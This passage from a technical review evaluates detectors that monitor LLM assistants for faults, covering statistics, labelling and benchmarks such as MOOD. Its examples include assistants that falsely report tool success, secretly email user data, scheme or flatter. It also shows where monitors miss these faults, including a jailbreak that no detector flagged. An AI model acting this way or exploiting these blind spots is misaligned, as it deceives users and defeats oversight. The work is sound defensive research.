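| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on all four tasks, so the detectors did fail on populations and sentiment. It had not learned to do so on three other tasks, including science questions, so a low score on those is weak evidence about the detectors.

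Nearly all of Mistral's easy science questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", and the average AUROC on these questions was 0.52. This shift in answers may have hidden the change from Alice to Bob.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* found that none of the more elaborate methods, including one that estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer, consistently beat simpler ones that used only the hidden states. A supervised probe trained on common misconceptions had an AUROC of 0.64. Sparse autoencoders, which Pan suggests as a next step, did about as well on Llama as Mahalanobis distance, at 0.73 to 0.74. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging and says the team is giving the work lower priority.

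The best predictor of success was how far apart Alice's and Bob's hidden states were, relative to their overall spread:

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average hidden states for Alice and Bob, and tr(Σ) is the total variance over all directions. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the earlier example with 3,072 directions, the recipe's shift of 1 standard deviation in 500 of them gives an S of about 0.16, while a shift of 3 standard deviations in a single direction gives about 0.003. If flattery changes the hidden states only slightly, distance-based detectors will probably miss it. An operator can't calculate S in advance because it requires examples of the bad behaviour.

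### Norms that differ between places and products

The right level of detail or familiarity depends on who is talking. Pawar and colleagues cite research showing that people apply Grice's maxims according to shared assumptions, which vary between cultures. In their own data, from forums about seven countries, replies written from an insider's point of view were more likely to use human-like language, and the strength of this link varied by country. A detector that flags warmth could therefore raise more false alarms in some countries than in others.

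The choice of annotators may matter within a country too. In the Japanese breakdown data, the researchers who labelled the older set agreed with each other more than the members of the public who labelled the other set, with a kappa of 0.28 compared with 0.20. Higashinaka and colleagues suggest this is because researchers have some idea of how a chatbot behaves. The researchers also found no breakdown in 58% to 59% of replies, compared with 37% for the public, although the two groups labelled different conversations.

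Conversational norms differ between products. An assistant's story about its mother is out of place in a supermarket's customer service chat, but the user of a companion app may have asked for a character with a family. A detector fitted to one product would apply the wrong standard to the other.

The operator could write the standard down, so that a prompted judge can apply one policy to the supermarket and another to the companion app without new training data. A written policy might also reduce the false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench, where the simplest prompt is a question about whether a response contains misbehaviour, with no definition of the term. Yang and colleagues did not test a prompt with a detailed policy for each task.

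Even written rules need interpretation. Pawar and colleagues gave their judge written criteria for relation, and the annotators still disagreed about many of its labels. Exceptions make interpretation harder, as the SafePyramid results showed. "Do not be pushy" leaves the judge to decide how much persuasion is too much. "Do not recommend a plan again after the member has declined it" is much easier to check, but it would allow an assistant to keep warning the member about the dangers of being underinsured.

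## The labelled data and tests each approach needs

To build a detector, a developer fits it, chooses its layer and other settings, sets its threshold, and tests it. One-class detectors and supervised classifiers need different data for fitting. For the later steps they need much the same data, most of it labelled.

| Step | One-class detector | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Normal turns | Turns labelled acceptable or bad |
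| Layer and other settings | Labelled turns, or a choice made in advance | Labelled turns left out of the fitting |
| Threshold for a chosen false positive rate | Fresh normal turns | Fresh normal turns |
| Threshold for a chosen recall | Fresh labelled faults | Fresh labelled faults |
| Final test | Labelled turns of both kinds, unused in any earlier step | The same |

A prompted judge doesn't need to be trained on labelled turns, but its developer still needs some to check whether the wording of the rule works, and others for the final test.

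### What "no labels" covers

A paper's claim that a detector needs no labels usually applies only to fitting the detector. Pan's one-class SVM, for example, still needed 40 labelled texts to set its threshold and test it.

Choosing a layer often depends on labels too. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) lists the best layer for a hallucination probe in three models on three data sets. It was layer 12, 13 or 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, 14 or 16 in Mistral 7B, and always 18 in Qwen2.5 7B. Finding these layers required labelled answers. Chen and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, taking one from the middle or later part of each model without checking which gave the highest AUROC. This may lower accuracy somewhat, but it leaves the test result unbiased.

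Choosing the best setting on the test data overstates its performance, as with Pan's layers, and the effect is largest when the test is small. If detectors on 28 layers are each truly 80% accurate and make independent errors, there is an 87% chance that the best will score 95% or more on a 20-item test. On a large test, the effect can be close to zero. *Grounding Probes* (2026) picked the best of 84 combinations of settings on half of its data and scored it on the other half, repeating this 400 times. Scoring it on the first half overstated the AUROC by only 0.002.

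Testing a detector only on normal turns can show how often it raises false alarms, but not what it misses. For example, a detector that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero on such a test.

### Setting a threshold from normal turns

A developer without labelled faults can still choose a false positive rate. They score normal turns that weren't used for fitting and set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. For a target of 5% with 1,000 turns, 50 of them should score above the threshold.

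The rate on later turns will differ from 5% because the batch is only a sample. If scores are independent and no two are equal, the position of the threshold in the sorted list is enough to calculate the likely range:

| Fresh normal turns | Turns above the threshold | 95% range for the rate on new turns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.2% to 24.9% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% |
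| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Chen and colleagues prove a simpler guarantee. If q is the target rate and m the number of fresh turns, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is no higher than

q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

With 1,000 turns, this guarantees with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 9.3%. The formula is conservative because it covers every possible threshold at once. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 18,400 turns. They propose this procedure for deployment but didn't set a threshold in their own experiments.

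With 20 normal turns, the smallest non-zero false positive rate a developer can observe is 1/20, or 5%. If the detector flags none of the 20, the 95% upper limit on its true false positive rate is still about 14%. In general, the limit p after n normal turns without an alarm satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 normal turns without an alarm.

The turns used to set a detector's threshold need to be different from those used to fit it. *DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that depart from a set procedure, for example by skipping a step in a booking. Its detectors learned from correct dialogues which steps usually follow which, and flagged a dialogue if it contained a sufficiently improbable step. The researchers set the thresholds to flag about 5% of the dialogues used for fitting, but the detectors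 flagged 12% to 16% of new correct dialogues. This is probably because a model built by counting sequences gives a rare sequence a reasonable probability if it appeared in the fitting data, but gives a low probability to a harmless sequence that did not.

The 5% target in that study applied to whole dialogues. An operator who sets a 5% false-alarm rate per reply will wrongly flag about 40% of harmless ten-reply conversations, if the errors are independent.

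Faults mixed in with the "normal" turns limit recall here, as they do in the fitting data. If 0.5% of the batch are faults and the threshold is set to flag 0.1% of the batch, at least four in five of those faults will go unflagged.

### How large a test has to be

An exact confidence interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the test result. If a detector gets all n cases right, the lower end of the 95% interval is the p that solves pⁿ = 0.025.

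| Test result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 faults caught | 69% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 faults caught | 55% to 99.7% |
| 20 of 20 turns classified correctly | 83% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 faults caught | 82% to 95% |
| 450 of 500 faults caught | 87% to 92% |

A detector that gets one turn in six wrong could therefore still get a perfect score on a test the size of Pan's.

For AUROC, the size of the smaller class matters most. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on two small models' answers to 200 trivia questions. One model got only 12 questions right and the other only 5. The 95% intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), one set of labelled answers contained only hallucinations, so its AUROC was undefined.

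*From Tokens to Semantics* also found that the leading detector's interval overlapped with a competitor's on every data set, and it sensibly treats close rankings as inconclusive. But overlap alone doesn't show that two detectors are equally good. Suppose one catches 90 of 100 faults and another catches 80. Their intervals, 82% to 95% and 71% to 87%, overlap. If the first caught every fault that the second did, though, it also caught ten that the second missed. With two equally good detectors, all ten differences would favour the same detector only about once in 500 tests. Developers should therefore compare detectors turn by turn on the same data.

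### When faults are rare

Suppose the insurance assistant produces 100,000 turns, of which 500 are faults. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 450 of the faults and also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 acceptable turns. Its precision is 450/5,425, or 8.3%, so a reviewer has to read about twelve flagged turns to find one fault.

If π is the share of faults, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

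precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to drop to 0.45%. To confirm a rate that low, the developer would need to test about 660 normal turns and get no alarms.

The same arithmetic may explain an apparent failure in medicine. In *Comparison of anomaly detection and supervised learning for acute myeloid leukemia* (2026), a one-class SVM used to detect leukaemia cells had an F1 of 0.73 in a sample where about 41% of the cells were leukaemic and 0.08 in one where about 1% were. The rarity of leukaemic cells in the second sample is enough to account for the drop, which the paper presents as a sign that the detector generalises poorly. If the detector's recall was 91%, as in the study's cross-validation, and neither its recall nor its false positive rate changed between the samples, F1 would have fallen to about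 0.04.

Measuring recall also takes a lot of labelling when faults are rare. The insurer can label all 5,425 flagged turns to learn the precision, but the missed faults are among the other 94,575. If a reviewer checks 1,000 of those at random and finds no faults, the fault rate across all 94,575 could still be 0.3%, which would mean about 283 missed faults and a recall of only 61%. The insurer could get a better estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and weighting the results accordingly. But the sample could still easily miss a false physiotherapy limit with a very low score.

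### AUROC and precision-recall area

If the scores of faults and acceptable turns follow bell curves of equal width, the insurer's detector, with 90% recall at a 5% false positive rate, would have an excellent AUROC of 0.98. This means a randomly chosen fault would outscore a randomly chosen acceptable turn 98% of the time. But on average, about 1,900 of the 99,500 acceptable turns would still outscore a randomly chosen fault.

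The area under the precision-recall curve shows this problem. A common way to calculate it is to lower the threshold until the detector catches one more fault, record the precision, repeat this for every fault, and average the precisions. Random scores give an area about equal to the share of faults.

In the earlier table of ten scored replies, the precision is 1/1 when the detector catches the recipe, 2/3 at the divorce advice, 3/4 at the sales pitch and 4/7 at the false limit. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average of these four values, 0.75. If there were 100 copies of each acceptable reply, the AUROC would still be 0.79, but the area would fall to 0.27.

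Two benchmarks report both measures. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns eight collections of labelled texts into tests for one-class detectors by treating one category as the anomaly, such as entertainment stories in BBC News. It fits the detectors to 70% of the normal texts and tests them on the remaining normal texts and all the anomalies. *AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) gives language models the test texts from five of these collections, along with the names of either the normal categories or all the categories.

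The table shows AUROC, followed by the area under the precision-recall curve. LOF is the local outlier factor, and LUNAR is a neural network that builds on the same idea. Both use OpenAI's embeddings. CVDD is a one-class network that uses older word vectors.

| Detector | AG News | BBC News | N24News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.11 | 0.50 / 0.10 |
| CVDD | 0.60 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.30 | 0.75 / 0.29 |
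| LOF | 0.89 / 0.54 | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.22 |
| LUNAR | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, normal categories named | 0.93 / 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, all categories named | 0.93 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.90 |

The two measures can rank detectors differently. On N24News, LOF has a higher AUROC than CVDD but a smaller area under the precision-recall curve. On AG News, naming the anomalous category left GPT-4o's AUROC at 0.93 but lowered its precision-recall area from 0.72 to 0.63. All these precision-recall areas would probably be much lower on the insurer's traffic, where anomalies make up only 0.5% of turns, compared with about 10% to 12% of these test sets.

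Some of *NLP-ADBench*'s other figures must be wrong. For example, it reports that one detector has an AUROC of 0.71 and an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.84 on its Emotion data. Given the share of anomalies in that data, no ranking with that AUROC could have an AUPRC above about 0.73.

The gap is larger still for rarer targets. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to detect the exact tokens at which hallucinations begin, which made up 2.4% of one test set. A simple probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but an area of only 0.33. A more elaborate design had a slightly lower AUROC and a slightly higher area, 0.36, although both results come from a single training run.

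AUROC also can't show whether a detector stays precise when anomalies are rare, because it doesn't depend on their share of the data. In *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?*, Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025) mixed anomalous texts into normal ones at shares of 1%, 2.5% and 5%. The share had little effect on AUROC, which they take as evidence that language models are robust to extreme imbalance, but AUROC would have stayed stable even if precision had fallen sharply.

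### Getting labels that people agree on

Annotators need written guidelines that state the assistant's scope, the document to check and the rule to apply, and that give examples of borderline cases. It makes sense to have two people label the same small batch separately, discuss where they differ, revise the guidelines, and try again on new turns.

Raw agreement is misleading when faults are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 turns as faults, and 25 of these are the same turns. They agree on 95% of the turns, but they would have agreed on 90.5% if each had marked 5% at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

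κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.47 is much less reassuring than an observed agreement of 95%, and it fits with each annotator confirming only half of the faults the other marked.

Even if annotators wrongly mark only 1% of acceptable turns as bad, the insurer's 100,000 turns will yield 995 false faults alongside at most 500 real ones. A second annotator should therefore check every turn that the first marks as bad.

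Annotators will disagree about some turns even with good guidelines. Discarding those turns would make the test easier than real traffic. The developer can instead keep every annotator's label and either report results separately for clear and disputed turns or score the detector on how well it predicts the distribution of annotators' labels, as the breakdown challenge did.

Labels made for one task may not suit another. In the AG News dataset, *NLP-ADBench* treats world news as anomalous and business news as normal. Two of the anomalies Li and colleagues print are a report on US stocks and one on Indian shares. Most readers would probably call both business news, so a detector that classed them as normal would be marked wrong for a reasonable decision.

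Automatic rules take little effort to apply but are crude. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of a list of phrases, including "cannot" and "don't". This rule would count "You don't need a referral for physiotherapy" as a refusal. The paper labels sycophancy with lists of words for agreement and disagreement, which would miss a compliment that uses none of them.

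### Generating faults instead of waiting for them

The insurer would have to label about 20,000 random turns to find 100 real faults. Many researchers avoid this work by creating the faults themselves. *PersonaDrift* (2025), a benchmark for monitoring people with dementia through their language, inserts off-topic replies into simulated conversation logs, so those replies are already labelled.

For DialFork, Burdisso and colleagues had two copies of a language model play user and assistant in 2,134 correct dialogues. They then replayed each dialogue up to one of four points, secretly told the assistant to misbehave in one of four ways from there on, and let it continue. Using every combination of point and misbehaviour produced 34,144 faulty dialogues, each with a known starting point for the fault.

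Thirty annotators rated how well a sample of conversations followed the procedure, before they knew how the researchers had made each conversation. The researchers then revealed the hidden instruction behind each faulty conversation, and annotators confirmed that the assistant had followed it in 91% of them. For correct conversations, the researchers showed a made-up instruction instead. Annotators said the assistant had followed it in 8% of them, which measures how readily people agree with a suggestion.

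The labels are good, but the same model wrote every dialogue and made only mistakes that the researchers had thought of. Burdisso and colleagues warn that detectors may behave differently on natural conversations. The contrast between GovTech's scores on generated messages and JPMorgan's on real queries suggests that the difference can be large.

Generated normal examples carry a different risk, because a one-class detector treats whatever examples it receives as normal. Yang and colleagues fitted detectors to ten real texts per normal category, with and without extra texts from GPT-4o. One detector was an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds each embedding and flags those it rebuilds badly. On BBC News, the extra texts raised the autoencoder's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.84, while Deep SVDD's fell from 0.61 to 0.59. On text messages, where spam was the anomaly, the autoencoder's fell from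 0.50 to 0.43 and Deep SVDD's from 0.64 to 0.31. The paper prints identical figures to four decimal places for the other three collections, presumably because of a copying error, so its averages are unreliable.

### Designing a fair test

A test should include anomalies close to the permitted subject as well as distant ones, and report the results separately. Barrett and colleagues tested DATE, a language model trained only on normal text. Its AUROC for detecting news about trade was 0.89 to 0.91 when the normal topics were company earnings and acquisitions. Its AUROC for detecting posts about operating systems or windowing software was only 0.65 to 0.77 when the normal topic was computer hardware. On the same posts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 0.90 and 0.97 when they were told which topics were normal and which were not, but about 0.5 when they were only asked to find the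 posts that didn't belong. An insurer whose chatbot doesn't cover car insurance should test its detector on car insurance questions as well as unrelated ones, such as requests for cocktail recipes.

The developer should also hold out whole kinds of fault. A random split puts flattery in both the training and the test data, so the result measures how well the classifier recognises flattery after training on examples of it. To estimate how it would handle a new kind of fault, the developer has to train it without any flattery, test it on flattery, and then repeat this for each other kind. The earlier guard model missed more cheating after it learned to catch insecure code, so training on one kind of fault doesn't necessarily improve detection of another. A one-class detector's fitting data contains no faults to remove, but the developer must not use the held-out kind to choose the layer or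 threshold.

Related turns belong together, either all in the training data or all in the test data. Each correct dialogue in DialFork has 16 faulty variants that share its opening, and real conversations also contain near-repeats. If related turns are divided between the two sets, the detector can score well by recognising text similar to what it was trained on.

Tests also need to include harmless changes, such as a new language, product or group of customers. When Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to their test, the AUROC of one of their one-class detectors fell from 0.76–0.94 to 0.27–0.75 across six models. For some models, the detector therefore gave the new harmless text higher suspicion scores than the unsafe text. After the researchers adjusted the scores using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, AUROC rose to at least 0.96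 for every model. But the labelled sample came from the same two sources as the test, so the result doesn't show how well the adjusted detector would work on text from another source.

Finally, every test needs a control that uses only surface features of the text, such as word counts, length or overlap with the prompt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu mark a detector's result as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of their text-only control's. They chose that margin because it is about twice the typical uncertainty in their scores. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, a simple measure of word overlap between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.72 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.69 for semantic entropy. That test had only 12 correct answers, so the ranking could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to use the more elaborate methods.

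## One-class and supervised detectors compared on the same conversations

Two studies from 2026 ran both kinds of detector on the same conversations, with apparently conflicting results. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, published in May, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues found that supervised guard models missed most faults of kinds they hadn't trained on, and that adding one-class detectors caught some of them. In September, Chen and colleagues found that a supervised probe clearly outperformed all seven one-class detectors they tried. The results probably differ mainly because of which faults the supervised detectors had already seen.

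### One probe and seven one-class detectors

Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe replies from each of six models. Some replies answered maths, coding or general-knowledge questions, and others were harmless answers or refusals from three safety benchmarks. The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples covered harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks from eight attack methods. Every detector used the hidden state at the last token of a reply. The one-class detectors were trained on 80% of the safe replies, while the probe was also trained on unsafe ones.

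The table shows AUROC, followed by recall at a 5% false positive rate, for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The middle column gives the best one-class result on each measure, so its two figures can come from different detectors.

| Model | Supervised probe | Best one-class result | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 / 96.4% | 0.914 / 69.4% | 0.829 / 69.4% |
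| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 / 90.5% | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.841 / 18.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 / 95.7% | 0.942 / 63.9% | 0.885 / 25.2% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 / 94.8% | 0.925 / 72.5% | 0.850 / 56.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 / 94.2% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.886 / 51.2% |

The AUROC gap between the probe and the best one-class detector is only 0.04 to 0.08, which Chen and colleagues consider acceptable when nobody knows the faults in advance. The gap in recall is much larger, at 22 to 45 percentage points. At the same false positive rate, the probe would catch about 450 of 500 unsafe replies from Llama 3, while the best one-class detector would catch about 230.

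The one-class SVM, which Pan used, had nearly the same AUROC on Ministral and Llama 3, but its recall was 69% on one and 19% on the other. Deep SVDD did worse than guessing on three of the five models. On the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, no one-class detector had an AUROC above 0.80, while the probe reached 0.98.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Two of the one-class detectors were Chen and colleagues' own, and both use a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. An encoder turns the hidden state a into features z, and a decoder tries to rebuild a from z:

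z = ReLU(W_E a + b_E)

â = W_D z + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make this sum as small as possible, on average, over the safe replies:

‖a − â‖² + β‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt hidden state. The second adds up the sizes of the features, so the network keeps a feature at zero unless using it reduces the error enough. The constant β sets how large that reduction must be. For Llama 3 8B, the hidden state's 4,096 entries become 16,384 features, of which about 66 are above zero for an average reply.

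The autoencoder is based on the idea that a language model represents each concept as a direction in its hidden states, and represents more concepts than a hidden state has entries. A single entry is therefore involved in representing many concepts. Ideally, each feature of the autoencoder corresponds to just one concept, such as medical vocabulary or a polite refusal.

### FreqMask-KM, step by step

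The simpler of the two detectors, FreqMask-KM, fits a map of normal replies in this feature space:

1. Encode every safe reply as a list of features.
2. Group the replies with K-means, which assigns each reply to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its replies, and repeats. The researchers used 50 to 200 groups, depending on the model.
3. Count how often each feature is above zero across all the safe replies, and keep the k most frequent, with k between 25 and 400. This selection is the mask.
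4. Encode a new reply and find the nearest centre μ, using all the features.
5. Add up the differences between the reply and that centre over the features in the mask M, and flag the reply if the total exceeds the threshold:

s(x) = Σⱼ∈M |zⱼ − μⱼ|

Suppose the mask keeps three features and the nearest centre is (4, 0, 2). A reply at (3.5, 0.2, 2.3) scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1, and a reply at (1, 0, 7) scores 3 + 0 + 5 = 8.

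The mask keeps the most common features, and these can help separate safe from unsafe replies even though a rare feature might be the clearest sign of a fault. Chen and colleagues found that safe and unsafe replies in the same group mostly had the same mask features above zero, but differed in how strong those features were. They checked only the features in the mask, so unsafe replies may have had distinctive features outside it. However, removing the mask to use all the features didn't help much. It lowered AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss and 0.09 on Gemma, and changed it by no more than 0.014 on the other models.

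The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate mask for each group and, for some models, also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each group. It scores each reply by the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the hidden state, and flags replies with high error.

Chen and colleagues argue that these methods work because similar replies share a small set of active features, so far fewer dimensions matter. Within a typical group of Llama 3's replies, 22 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. This supports the earlier point that the number of entries in a hidden state overstates how many ways replies differ.

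The evidence that a detector needs to use these local groups is weaker. When FreqMask-KM used a separate mask for each group, its average AUROC over the five larger models fell from 0.904 to 0.790. The new methods are also only slightly better than much older ones. Mahalanobis distance, which uses neither groups nor an autoencoder, averaged 0.893, and a Gaussian mixture averaged 0.903.

### Settings chosen with labels

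Chen and colleagues fitted the one-class detectors without unsafe examples but chose their settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to calculate. Performance depended heavily on these settings. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was 0.91 with 50 groups but only 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3 with 100 groups, its AUROC was 0.38 with a mask of 50 features and 0.92 with a mask of 200. As with the kernels compared earlier, Chen and colleagues could not have told which settings worked from safe replies alone.

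They fixed the layer in advance. In a later check on jailbreaks alone, their layer was the best of those tried for Llama 3 and GPT-oss, but not for Gemma, where FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.83 at their layer and 0.96 at layer 12.

The best one-class results in the table are optimistic because the researchers used labels to choose the settings, and the table shows the best of seven detectors for each model. The probe's lead might be larger in practice, at least on faults like those in its training data.

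### Seven kinds of fault left out of training

Supervised detectors are harder to test on new faults, because the developers of most guard models have already trained them on so many. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own, on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and left out seven kinds of fault. Their benchmark is called MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. (It is a separate project from AdaGuard, one version of which also has a first author named Feng.)

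Two of the seven faults involve tools, functions the assistant can call. In one example, the assistant tries to create a playlist, receives an error, and tells the user the playlist is ready. In another, it secretly emails the user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is a prime number. "Scheming" means the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan, and "controlling" means it steers users towards actions that will harm them.

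The table shows recall for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The second column adds perplexity and Mahalanobis distance. For the last column, the researchers added six of the seven kinds of fault to the guard's training data and tested it on the one left out.

| Fault | Guard alone | Guard plus one-class detectors | Guard trained on the other six |
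|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar faults | 90.8% | 91.1% | – |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| **Average of the seven new faults** | **31.3%** | **39.2%** | **51.8%** |

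Feng and colleagues report that the one-class detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include the familiar faults, so they overstate recall on new faults. For the seven new kinds of fault alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The guard did best on controlling replies, which may also have been the fault that appeared most often in the training data. The researchers used a language model to search that data for each fault, and it flagged controlling replies in 7.8% of the conversations and every other fault in less than 3%. They attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes.

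The researchers trained five guards and took the highest of their scores, but average recall on the new faults fell slightly, to 29.5%. The guards gave very similar scores, so they tended to miss the same conversations.

### Adding the scores together

A guard model's score and a Mahalanobis distance are on very different scales. The distances in MOOD typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard's raw scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues combine them with a weight λ:

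S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

S_OOD is the one-class score ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). When it uses both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, it is the average of the two on a common scale. λ is the largest value that doesn't reduce recall on familiar faults at a 1% false positive rate, so that recall stays at about 91% by design. Choosing λ also requires labelled faults, though not of the new kinds.

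In this invented example, λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5.

| Conversation | Guard score | Mahalanobis distance | Combined score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation of a deductible | −4 | 60 | 2.0 | no |
| Abusive reply, a familiar fault | 4 | 65 | 10.5 | yes |
| Gushing flattery, a new fault | −2 | 80 | 6.0 | yes |
| False physiotherapy limit in the usual style | −4 | 61 | 2.1 | no |
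| Correct answer in Swahili | −5 | 130 | 8.0 | yes |

The one-class score flags the flattery, which the guard would have passed, but it also wrongly flags the Swahili answer. Both detectors score the false limit as normal.

The results in MOOD follow a similar pattern. Adding perplexity alone raised recall on extreme sycophancy from 49.9% to 58.6%, because many words in a gushing reply are unexpected. It lowered recall on false reports about tools from 0.6% to 0.1%, because only a few tokens in those conversations are surprising and their effect is diluted, as described earlier. These false reports are the closest thing in MOOD to hallucinations, because the assistant contradicts a result it has just received.

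Adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 8.5% and on insecure code from zero to 1.8%. Feng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a larger guard model to see why it helped with some faults more than others. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and so did the sycophantic and controlling ones, so the detector had little novelty to measure. They argue that a model can discard distinctions that didn't matter in its training, so a conversation can be new to the developer without looking new in the guard's hidden states.

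Much of the one-class part's success also depended on labels. Mahalanobis distance raised average recall on the new faults to 38.1% when it used the trained guard's hidden states. When it used hidden states from the original Gemma model, before training on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, recall never exceeded 32.7%, barely more than the guard achieved alone.

The size of the gain also varied between models. Feng and colleagues report that a Qwen guard with 1.5 billion parameters, plus one-class detectors, matched or beat a guard 20 times larger. On the seven new faults, the small combination averaged 29.9% and the large guard 28.5%. With Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter guard averaged 32.9% alone, while a 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 27.4%. Adding both detectors to the larger Gemma guard raised its average by only about half a percentage point. The researchers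 suspect they trained this guard poorly, since they used the same settings for every size.

### More kinds of labelled fault

Training the guard on the other six faults raised average recall more than adding the one-class detectors did. Most of the difference came from scheming and the two tool faults. The tool faults resemble each other, so learning one probably helped with the other. On jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling replies, the one-class detectors gave better results without extra labelled faults.

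Feng and colleagues are more cautious about training on more kinds of fault, and conclude that it helps only with some faults. They also trained separate guards that each saw one extra fault, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant guards flagged it. This union caught 47.0% on average, close to the 51.8% for one guard trained on all six extra faults.

But the comparison favours the union. Each of its guards can flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guard flags 1%. At equal false positive rates, the single guard's lead would probably be larger.

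A company that has labelled examples of several kinds of fault should probably train on all of them before relying on a one-class detector to catch other kinds. The two approaches can work together, although MOOD doesn't include a guard that combines the extra training with one-class detectors.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The detectors in both studies caught most familiar faults. The MOOD guard caught 90.8% of them at a 1% false positive rate, and Chen and colleagues' probe caught between 90.5% and 96.4% on the larger models at a 5% false positive rate.

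Chen and colleagues don't report testing the probe on a kind of fault it hadn't trained on. They don't say exactly where its unsafe training examples came from, but the only unsafe data they describe come from the three benchmarks used in the test, so the probe very likely trained on the same kinds of fault it had to detect. They call the probe a reference ceiling and acknowledge that supervised methods work only to the extent that their labels cover the faults that occur in use.

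The one-class detectors had no such help, since every fault was new to them. MOOD shows how much worse a supervised detector can do when the faults are new to it too. But it doesn't show whether a one-class detector would do better, because Feng and colleagues report perplexity and Mahalanobis distance only in combination with a guard. The 46% to 73% recall in Chen and colleagues' study isn't comparable, since they measured it on different faults and at a false positive rate five times as high.

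One experiment gives a reason to doubt that one-class detectors catch new attacks in general. Chen and colleagues used a jailbreak that keeps adjusting the text it adds to a harmful request until the model complies. It succeeded on 49 of 50 requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2 1.5B, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them. The attack was designed only to overcome the model's refusals, so it evaded the detector by accident. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method is suited to detecting new faults from people who aren't adapting their attacks, and they advise against using it in place of a supervised system.

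No replication of either study seems to have appeared so far.

### Harmless conversations in a new language

The main drawback of adding a one-class detector is false alarms under benign shift, a harmless change that makes conversations unlike the fitting data. Feng and colleagues measured this by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added.

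The guard's perfect result may be less impressive than it looks, because MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, and a guard that flagged nothing in that language would have scored just as well.

If 2% of an insurer's 100,000 safe conversations were in Swahili, the combined detector would raise about 1,970 false alarms on those and 980 on the rest. The Swahili conversations would roughly triple the reviewers' wasted work.

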